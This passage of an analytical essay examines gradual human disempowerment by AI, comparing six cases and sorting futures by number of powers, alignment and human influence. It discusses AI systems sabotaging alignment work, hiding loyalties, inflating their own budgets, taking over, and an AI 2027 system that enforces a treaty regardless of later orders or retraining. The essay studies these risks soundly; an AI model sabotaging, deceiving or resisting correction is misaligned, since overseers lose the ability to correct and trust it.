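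Governments have the same problem with each other. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't let either country check what the other is building. Companies can ask a government to enforce an agreement between them, but there is no government above the United States and China. The two countries could jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty, if both were willing to obey it.

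## What the six cases share and where they differ

Most of the six cases begin when somebody stops needing people. An employer automates its staff's jobs, or a government can do without its taxpayers and soldiers. The cases differ in who gains the influence that people lose, and in whether anyone can take it back.

| Case | What drives the loss | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs rival powers? | Who loses influence | What could reverse it |
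|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated companies | Firms that keep people in charge lose business, and checking AI's work is expensive | Only for the ending in which everyone dies | Needs rival firms; rival states weaken regulation | Staff, neighbours, and owners who stop supervising | Liability for damage, cheaper checking, rules shared between countries |
| Economy without labour | Income moves from wages to capital | No | No, but competing countries find capital harder to tax | People who own little; everyone, if wealth ends up with trusts, companies or machines that answer to nobody | A share of capital for everyone |
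| State without citizens | The government no longer needs people's taxes or cooperation | No | No | Citizens and officials, but not the ruler | Legal guarantees, won while the state still needs people |
| Machine-made culture | Machines make and select ideas, and harmful ideas no longer weaken a society | No | No | Potentially everyone, including leaders | Readers' control over what they see; more variety among AI systems |
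| Personal AI representatives | Institutions can afford more and better AI than individuals | Not for weak bargaining; an adviser that fosters dependence is misaligned | No | People with weak or flattering advisers | Guaranteed computing power, independent testing |
| Rival leaders | Each leader fears that the other will hand over to AI first | Usually, if the leaders themselves are to lose control | Yes | Everyone, possibly including the leaders | An agreement that each side can check |

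### Misalignment or a few people on top

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He finds gradual disempowerment useful for thinking about those two dangers, but doubts that it is an important separate danger.

Most of the cases fit this division. When machines replace workers and soldiers, the people who benefit are owners and rulers. A tenant whose AI is outmatched by the landlord's AI loses to another person, the landlord. Companies act against their own shareholders only in the version where the software has opaque goals.

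Culture fits this pattern less well because it can change what powerful people want. If presidents and chief executives came to believe that AI deserved to inherit the world, they could hand it over on purpose, and their AI systems would be obeying them. Leaders might also do it for selfish reasons, accepting a bargain in which they stay rich for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. One of the researchers behind the 2025 paper argued that each person who accepts such a bargain puts pressure on the rest, because even someone with long-term plans has to survive short-term competition from rivals who have traded away their future for an immediate advantage. The researcher also feared that people would knowingly build AI that seeks power, even if they knew how to build AI that doesn't.

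Davidson expects most people to refuse. He argues that they should become more cautious once they can look forward to very long and comfortable lives, because they will have more to lose. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes his thesis a judgment about likelihood. He had also asked for a version about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. The researcher objected that a danger can deserve attention without being that plausible, and Davidson qualified his text.

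### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system could count as aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. Under that definition, Kulveit thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need neither misalignment nor a small group that keeps power. But "aligned" could also mean carrying out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want together if they knew more and had thought for longer. He accepts that the danger does rely on misalignment in that sense. He expects many real systems to serve the institution that uses them instead.

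Imagine a software company builds an AI system for a city's housing office. If the system obeys its developer, it might steer the office towards the company's other products. If it serves the office, it might keep the waiting list long to protect the office's budget. If it serves the considered wishes of the city's people, it will try to house the families in greatest need, assuming people would want this after thinking it over.

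If "aligned" means serving humanity's considered wishes, Davidson's thesis is almost true by definition, since any outcome that people would reject on reflection counts as misalignment. His disagreement with Kulveit is about AI that obeys a developer or another principal, as in a human-aligned multipolar world. Davidson said that if such AI resolved conflicting wishes as well as a fairly competent human, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. (He was comparing two different worlds, since AI that behaved so well wouldn't seize power either.)

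He also doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long. He thinks the argument is most distinctive if AI systems never turn on people but keep serving them somewhat badly. During that time, people could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a human. If the systems were aligned enough to help, they would make their successors better aligned, and those successors would do the same for theirs. If they weren't, they would make little progress, perhaps because they were sabotaging the work, which is the familiar takeover danger, or perhaps because they cared only about getting good ratings for it.

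This is a good reason to think disobedience would not stay mild for years. It doesn't help the housing office, because better alignment research can't settle whether the system should serve the company, the office or the public. Companies might also leave a solution unused. One of Davidson's critics expects safe systems to perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition will keep companies from adopting the safe ones.

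### How losses spread

The same critic complained that Davidson had examined the economy on its own, when losses in one system can cause losses in another. The critic worried most that the public would come to believe in giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, and worried less that people would fail to get a basic income. Davidson asked why the systems wouldn't keep each other healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. If people keep their money, they can pay for the culture they like and keep control of the state.

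Either could happen, depending on how the systems affect each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence. Each point lost in the economy costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point lost in politics costs them another *b* points in the economy. If *ab* is between −1 and 1, the losses eventually settle at

total economic loss = 10/(1 − *ab*)

With made-up values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, the economic loss grows from 10 points to only 12.5. With 0.9 for both, it reaches almost 53. If *ab* is 1 or more, each loss keeps causing more loss until people have no influence left. But unemployment might make people more active in politics. If they gain half a point of political influence for each point they lose in the economy, *a* is −0.5, and with *b* still at 0.4, the economic loss shrinks from the initial 10 points to 8.3.

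American politics corrected the economy in this way during the Great Depression. With nearly a quarter of workers unemployed, voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, whose government created public jobs and, in 1935, set up old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. Those workers could vote, and employers expected to need them again. If machines replaced workers for good, the workers could still vote but could no longer threaten to strike. A healthy system can correct a failing one, so AI is more dangerous if it weakens the economy, the state and culture at the same time.

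Sharma and colleagues describe how individuals' reliance on AI assistants could affect a whole industry. Workers will probably compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If the assistant users get more done, employers will favour them, even if what they produce fits human values less well.

Davidson came to agree that ordinary competition could turn culture in favour of handing over power, even if people kept their money. He still preferred to describe this as pressure to rely on misaligned AI. A commenter on the 2025 paper listed three conditions that would keep most of these loops from starting: AI that doesn't tell its makers egregious lies, no strong property rights for AI until people have good reason to trust it, and no all-out war between major states. The commenter thought that if any of these conditions failed, the feedback between systems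 would make it difficult to restore.

### Would people react in time?

Davidson argues that people can deal with much of this as it happens, so he thinks much of the work can wait. A gradual loss of power gives people time to study it, and everyone would have a strong reason to stop the extreme version, in which no human keeps any power. By contrast, people may not see an AI takeover or a coup coming until it is too late, and whoever is behind it will fight back.

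People have made the same argument about climate change. Hilton considers it highly unlikely that runaway warming will cause human extinction, partly because climate change, unlike a pandemic or a nuclear war, is gradual enough to give people time to develop new technology such as nuclear fusion.

But climate change also shows how slowly people can respond to a problem they know about. Governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, yet greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024, up 2.3 per cent from 2023, according to the UN Environment Programme. *Introduction: Facing a World in extremis* describes climate change as invisible, gradual and often abstract, which makes it hard for people to grasp. A loss of influence is at least as abstract. No instrument measures it, and people's incomes may rise while it happens.

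Governments have dealt with some slow problems much better. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit these gases in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. Limiting them was easier because few companies made the gases and affordable substitutes existed. The leading AI systems also come from only a few companies, but a firm that stops using AI may have no substitute that is nearly as cheap.

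Acting early matters because the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who thought human extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but an irreversible loss of control might be only 1 to 5. Mowshowitz found that timeline plausible. He also expects stopping people from using AI to be harder than stopping companies from developing it, since every firm and government that gained from using it would have to hold back.

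People could also become less able to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which outrage over selected issues makes human debate look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then get out of practice at governing, until they can no longer challenge the decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces might go unnoticed until humans have given up their authority. It suggests tracking trends to catch such losses early.

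Good AI advice would make these losses easier to notice, but leaders would still have to want the advice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela. Those economists would have advised against the controls, but he imposed them.

### A society that fights back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička questions whether people would let the process run that far. He accuses gradual scenarios of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He focuses on the 2025 paper and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that both take uninterrupted technological progress for granted and include only feedback that makes the danger worse.

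Jedlička expects people to organise and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the early 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and incomes depend on AI companies. He expects countries to respond differently. The European Union might cushion job losses with its stronger worker protections, while China's Communist Party might control how people use AI. A loss of influence that is both global and permanent therefore seems unlikely to him.

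This resistance could begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI. A prediction can cause what it predicts, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will, but it can also prevent the outcome if it alarms enough people. The company chiefs who called for limits on AI in 2026 reacted in roughly this way, though they hadn't yet got the law they wanted.

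Jedlička's critique is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument can hold even if progress is interrupted, as long as machines eventually replace people, and they discuss why resistance might fail. Jedlička acknowledges that they expect security forces with AI to hold off a revolution, but he thinks they discuss conflict too briefly.

His historical examples also give little comfort, since the machine-breakers' effect was mostly short-lived. He notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. He allows that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before people suddenly rebel. By then, machines might be doing the policing. His critique makes a smooth, uniform decline seem less likely, but people could still lose their influence after a fight.

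### When giving up influence is a loss

People often give up influence without regretting it, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon decide where to cut. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. He says humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Aligned AI might give people more control over what happens to them, because it would be better at getting the results they want.

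The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether losing influence is bad. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that the word "disempowerment" covers both relative disempowerment, in which humans live well on less than 1 per cent of the world's income, and much worse futures. He called the first outcome acceptable and more or less the default.

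Barnett has also argued that a peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view, which gives humans no special weight. He points out that most people gained from the industrial growth that cost the aristocracy its power. He also argues that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and compares them to children, whose parents expect them to grow up and pursue their own goals. He thinks humans and AI could trade to their mutual benefit under laws that protect both, just as the law today keeps each person fairly safe even though everyone else combined is far stronger. A critic asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

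Barnett's argument works best for AI systems that have interests of their own. If AI systems are obedient, the influence people lose goes to whoever the systems obey, which may be a company or a dictator. A company can't enjoy anything, so from an impartial point of view its growing share of the world is a gain only if somebody benefits from it.

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud answers that existing humans should decide. He would be very surprised if the best possible future required everyone alive today to die or have a terrible time. If people stay in control and conclude that other beings should inherit the universe, they can still arrange it, perhaps keeping Earth as a nature reserve. If they leave the matter to competition, he expects the winners to be beings that care only about growth. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance of doom, but said it would be only about 5 or 10 per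 cent if he valued whatever flourished under competition.

Wiblin objected that some things might be valuable whatever people think of them, in which case machines could do good without human approval. Duvenaud thought it safer for humans to keep control and then decide, but he didn't say which existing humans. If power is already concentrated, a few rulers could give away the future on everyone's behalf.

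The dispute matters less if people can take back what they hand over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 to 1 and separately considers the chance of losing it permanently. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. The French had little say over their government under German occupation in 1942, but they regained it within a few years. A comfortable society could have much more influence than the French had then and still be closer to losing it permanently.

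People need more than a legal right to take a job back from AI. Paris took over its water supply in 2010, when its contracts with two private companies ran out, and many of the companies' workers moved to the new public operator. A city that gave its waterworks to AI could also write an end date into the contract, but by then it might have no engineers who knew how to run the pumps. It could hire another company's AI if it could tell whether that AI was trustworthy. Keeping its engineers through a long trial would let the city find out whether AI does the job better, as Davidson expects, while it could still change its mind. But it would be paying engineers who had little to do, while a neighboring city that had let its engineers go charged less for water.

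## Does the number of powers sort these futures well?

The city that keeps idle engineers is under pressure because its neighbour charges less for water. If one authority ran every waterworks in the world, it could keep the engineers without being undercut. Reasoning like this has led many writers to sort futures first by polarity, meaning whether one power will rule or several will compete.

### Why writers count powers

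The habit of sorting futures by the number of powers owes a lot to Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) applies the term to very different worlds. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom groups these because each could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as an arms race, or a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everybody wanted. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

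His 2014 book *Superintelligence* devotes a chapter to worlds with several powers. It considers whether such a world would last, since a later jump in technology could give one power a decisive lead, or the powers could unite by treaty. It also discusses falling wages and compares workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. A world government would also have had reason to replace horses with tractors and lorries, but it could have decided to keep them, while a farmer with competitors couldn't afford to.

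Other writers count powers because they think the count affects human safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first such system attacks its rival as soon as it can. The rival starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the rival is 15 days behind. With modest uncertainty about each number, the chance that one system ends up alone is about 0.3 per cent. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, that outcome is nearly certain. The systems in this model are disloyal, but the same calculation would apply to a president with a loyal AI and a plan to disarm her rivals.

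Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* opens with a table that sorts scenarios by polarity and by how fast AI develops. He leaves the single-power column empty and divides the stories in the multipolar column into slow and fast. The production web is one of the slow stories. One of the fast stories is a "flash war", in which two countries each use AI to watch for an attack and promise to answer one with total destruction. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Everybody dies, both in the version where the machines retaliate by themselves and in the version where people retaliate on the machines' advice.

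A flash war needs at least two sides, but Critch accepts that a single power could also cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, as in the production web. He thinks this is more likely when many companies compete, because competition selects for those that produce fastest. He also asks readers to look for agent-agnostic processes rather than dwell on the speed of events. He therefore treats the number of powers as affecting how likely a bad process is, which is a weaker claim than his table might suggest.

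### Eight futures

Some classifications mix the number of powers with the quality of the result. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three main types of stable outcome: unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues class gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so a world with five great powers in which people had permanently lost their influence would be both multipolar and an existential catastrophe.

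Three separate questions distinguish these futures more clearly: whether the world has one power or several, whether AI systems do what their principals want, and whether people as a whole have kept their influence. The answers give eight kinds of future, and each has at least one plausible example.

| Powers | Do AI systems serve their principals? | People keep their influence | People lose it |
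|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Voters can remove the leaders of a democratic world government, whose AI systems obey the law | A world dictator commands a loyal robot army |
| One | No | A world government's AI inflates its own budget, but officials notice and replace it | A single AI system takes over the world |
| Several | Yes | Democracies agree to limit automation and give every citizen a share of capital | Companies and governments stop needing people, though every AI system obeys its principal |
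| Several | No | AI systems disobey their makers, but some of them need human allies against the others | The companies in Critch's production web pursue goals that nobody chose |

Some of these futures look more durable than others. The officials who catch a dishonest AI have to keep catching its successors. The idea of human allies in the last row comes from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states usually bring something to a coalition. Iceland had no army when it helped found NATO in 1949, but it had a useful position in the middle of the North Atlantic. People would likewise need to have something useful to the AI systems.

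The first row contains a world that most people would be glad to live in and one they would dread, though both have the same number of powers. Worlds with different numbers of powers can also be very alike. If ten dictators replaced the world dictator, each with a loyal robot army and a tenth of the territory, a woman living there still couldn't vote her ruler out, and a strike would achieve nothing because nobody would need her work.

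She might be able to leave, which is an advantage of the second world. A commenter on Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argued that much of the danger comes from people being unable to leave a society that disempowers them, and hoped that new technology would let them live by themselves in space colonies. Until then, she needs another country to take her in. Countries have often welcomed immigrants because they wanted workers, but a dictator with robots wouldn't have that reason to admit her.

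### The six cases under a world government

The number of powers could describe outcomes badly and still be an important cause of them. One way to test this is to imagine that a single world government has taken over, with no rivals, and ask which of the six cases would continue.

Rival leaders would stop competing, at least in the way they do now. A president would no longer have to hand her army to AI for fear that another president would do it first. Factions inside the government might still race to control it, and the winner would have power over more than a single country.

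Companies under a singleton could go on competing much as they do now. Bostrom stresses that a singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A supermarket chain under a world government would still lose customers to a cheaper chain, and its board would still have reason to automate. But the chain could no longer threaten to move to a country with looser rules, so regulators would have a better chance of restraining it.

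Wages would fall for the same reasons as before. Taxing the machines' owners would be much easier, because they would have no lower-tax country to invest in.

Citizens could have less leverage over a world government than over a national one. The European rulers Tilly studied bargained with their subjects because they had neighbours to fight. A world government would have none, so even before it had any robots, it would lack one of the oldest reasons rulers have had to listen to their people. Ending war would still be an enormous gain.

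A world government could improve culture or harm it. It could set rules for every platform, such as letting readers decide how their news is selected. But if it encouraged a harmful way of life, there would be no healthier society to overtake it or show people an alternative. A tenant would still bargain against a landlord with a better AI, unless the government guaranteed her an equally good one.

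So the number of great powers matters a great deal to one case and changes the remedies for most of the others. But it neither creates nor removes the basic cause in cases where an employer or government stops needing people.

### What one power could do about competition

The best argument for counting powers concerns what a singleton could do if it wanted to. Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), two decades before the term "gradual disempowerment" existed.

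He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and can buy mental skills from specialised suppliers. They buy arithmetic first, then the ability to put their thoughts into words, and finally the ability to make decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do this thinking themselves fall behind. The economy might end up full of brilliant systems with nobody conscious to enjoy the results. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious, but those who spend time on friends, music or their children lose out to those who only work.

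Bostrom considers two ways to prevent this. People could try to stop ruthless competitors from arising, but such competitors already exist, since some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to get ahead. Or people could change the incentives, for example by taxing the purchase of outside skills and subsidising the kinds of life they value. He prefers the second approach because it would leave the most productive uses of those skills in place.

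A single country that protected human ways of life in this way would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two equally large economies could each grow by 10 per cent a year, but one gives up 2 percentage points of growth for this protection. After a century it is about 2,200 times richer, but its share of the combined economy has fallen from a half to 14 per cent. A world government that made the same sacrifice would also end up 2,200 times richer instead of 13,800 times richer, but it would have no rival to overtake it. Bostrom writes that with several powers, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level". He adds that countries might drop their protections in advance if they foresaw that they would lose.

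The richer country might leave the other one alone. Bostrom distinguishes a group that loses all its resources and dies out from one that survives with a shrinking share of the total. This resembles the difference between absolute and relative disempowerment. He calls both outcomes disasters, the second because the winners use up space and matter that others would have put to better use.

He also explains why people couldn't just pay for what they value. Millions of people might want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

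All of this depends on how much the protection costs. Two percentage points a year is an assumption, and if Christiano is right that looking after people is cheap for a rich company, the true figure could be far smaller. Bostrom argued that if evolution is heading somewhere terrible, only a singleton could change its course. He didn't claim that it is, and he treated what to do now as a separate question. The argument also requires a singleton that cares about human life, since a dictator with no rivals could either protect people from competition or neglect them.

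### A machine to enforce the treaty

Rival powers might get the same benefit without a world government if something could hold them to an agreement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, an American and a Chinese AI system together design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Consensus-1 keeps enforcing the treaty regardless of any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

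It is hard to say how many powers this world has. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, including taxes. Consensus-1 would have the first ability, but it might lack the second if the treaty covered only weapons and computer chips. The two governments could then go on taxing people and running schools as they liked. Careful readers could agree about everything that happens in this world and still disagree about whether it has one power or two.

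*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* raises the same difficulty. It proposes a single international authority over the computing power that advanced AI needs, but also proposes giving every member state the means to halt dangerous AI.

The countries would first have to trust Consensus-1. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside, so the inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable test. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. A hidden loyalty in Consensus-1 would give one side control of both countries, or leave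 neither side in control. In the scenario, the Chinese system that helps design Consensus-1 is misaligned.

Consensus-1 is reliable because nobody can change its instructions. If governments could, each would fear that the other might do so. The main danger is that nobody can correct a mistake in the treaty either.

A more recent proposal is meant to avoid this. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the proposal, called Plan A, as a verified deal between the United States and China that would forbid AI from rapidly improving itself. Data centres that train the most advanced models would have to publish what they do, while those that serve customers could keep their work private. Several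 companies in several countries would reach similar abilities, so that no project built an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy computing power that the other had added since the deal began, for instance with a kill switch.

Plan A would deliberately keep many powers and make them compete less. If it worked, it would provide much of what Bostrom wanted from a singleton, and either side could still withdraw. It would still need inspections, though chips are easier to inspect than programs. A kill switch in a rival's hands also creates a new risk, because a false alarm could trigger it, as in Critch's flash war.

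### The price of having no rivals

A singleton has to keep watching for internal threats even after it has won. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared a coordinated world to a human body, which constantly spends resources on fighting cancer. If a world government requires every company to have human directors, a company that secretly does without them will grow faster than the rest, so the government has to find it while it is still small. Bostrom also thought that a stable singleton would have to regulate its own affairs closely enough to prevent internal challenges.

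The financial cost may be bearable, but surveillance that can find an illegal company can also find an opposition party. Bostrom notes that better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form and might then make it permanent.

He admits that if the wrong people end up in charge, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one country among many goes bad, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. East Germans could watch West German television, and in the summer of 1989 thousands of them left through Hungary, an exodus that helped bring down the government within months. People in a world state run like East Germany would have no other country to compare theirs with or escape to.

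Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar point about AI systems. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't share them, but if there are a large number, about a tenth of them should. They tentatively conclude that several powers are safer than one, unless the powers are likely to fight for a long time with people caught between them.

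The calculation works only if the systems' values are independent. If each of ten systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten come from the same training method and would share any flaw, the chance could still be only 10 per cent. When AI systems are loyal, the argument applies instead to the rulers they serve. A decent person is more likely to be in charge somewhere if there are ten governments rather than one, but this advantage is smaller if competition pushes all ten towards the same policies.

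Bostrom and his critics can both be right, because a singleton can stop a destructive race but removes the protection of having alternatives. Which matters more depends on how destructive the race is and how well people can control the singleton, and we can't learn either from the number of powers.

### Three other ways to sort

At least three changes would improve the scheme. We can see what they are good for by considering a parent in 2035 who wants to know whether the local secondary school will still be open and worth attending in 2045.

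The smallest change is to keep polarity as the first question and add human influence as the second. The parent then learns whether an arms race might use up the school's budget, and whether ending it would take a treaty or only a decision by a single world government. People can also partly forecast polarity, for instance from how far ahead the leading AI developer is. The second question separates the world republic from the world dictatorship. But it comes late, given how much human influence matters to the school, and the scheme still puts those two worlds next to each other.

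Another option is to ask about human influence first. From the answer, the parent learns whether families could make officials keep the school open, or reopen it if closing it proved a mistake. Of the three options, this one comes closest to what she wants to know and is the best for deciding which futures to aim for. But it mostly describes the result. She can't base a forecast on how much influence people will have in 2045 unless somebody can predict that influence first.

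The third option is to sort futures by how much competition disadvantages organisations that keep people in charge, rather than by the number of powers. If a country falls slightly behind each year because it educates children it will never need as workers, its government can probably accept that. If it could lose a war within five years as a result, those children's schools are at risk. This scheme also covers supermarkets and software firms, which a count of great powers leaves out. It puts Plan A and a mild world government close together despite their different numbers of powers, because in both an organisation could keep people in charge with little disadvantage.

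But weak competition doesn't protect people from a ruler who has no use for them. A world dictator with a loyal robot army may face hardly any competition, and he can close the school because he wants the building. So the third scheme also needs to include whether the people in charge still depend on the public or have to answer to it. It then explains more of the six cases than a count of powers does. Strong competition explains the automated companies and the rival leaders, and the loss of dependence explains the unneeded workers and citizens. The scheme explains culture less well, since an idea can spread through a society that is neither under competitive pressure nor badly governed.

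The number of powers is still useful for questions about war. A flash war requires at least two armed powers, so counting them is the first step in estimating its likelihood.

Duvenaud mentioned research that could help choose between such schemes. Researchers would train a language model only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well it predicts what happened next. They could then check whether giving the model the number of great powers improved its forecasts more than giving it a measure of how strongly those powers competed. However, machines have never replaced nearly all workers, so a scheme that did well on past events might still fail if they do.

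### How to measure influence

Two of these schemes are of limited use unless somebody can observe human influence, which is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would go beyond labour's share of income and track how many major company decisions AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely read and watched material comes mainly from AI. For the state, they propose measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them, and how much democratic procedures still affect policy.

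Most of these measures would show only how much AI does. One company might let AI make nine-tenths of its decisions while the owners can still reverse any of them. Another might employ people to sign every decision, though none would dare to refuse. A simple count of who decides would favor the second company, even though people have less control there.

Whether democratic procedures affect policy is a more relevant question, but researchers disagree about the answer even for the period before modern AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what Americans at different incomes wanted. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans wanted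 the same thing about nine times out of ten, and that when they disagreed, the middle-income group got its way nearly half the time. If researchers can't agree on how much influence citizens had in 1990, it will be hard to prove that citizens have lost a tenth of it by 2030.

Sorting these futures is difficult partly because people can get what they want without any influence, as a cat does when its owner happens to buy food it likes. What matters is whether the outcome would change if they wanted something else.

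In August 2025, Duvenaud described a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index as one of several emerging projects. It would track how much agency people are losing over time, but no values from it appear to be public as of early December 2026. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to collect indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. It focuses on AI's influence, so its figures would need careful interpretation before anyone used them to judge how much influence people still have.

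A single index would also have to combine different kinds of influence. A country that scores 20 out of 100 for the economy, 80 for politics and 50 for culture has the same average as one that scores 50 for all three. But voters in the first country may be able to use their political strength to win back a share of the economy, while those in the second have no obvious place to start. It would be more useful to report the three scores separately and to show how fast each is changing.

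Organisations could test control more directly. A city could run its waterworks without AI for one day a year and record what went wrong. A company's directors could ask for a list of the times they overruled their software last year and how long each change took to take effect. An empty list might mean that the software was always right, so they would also have to overrule it occasionally on something harmless, such as the colour of the delivery vans, and check whether the change was made.
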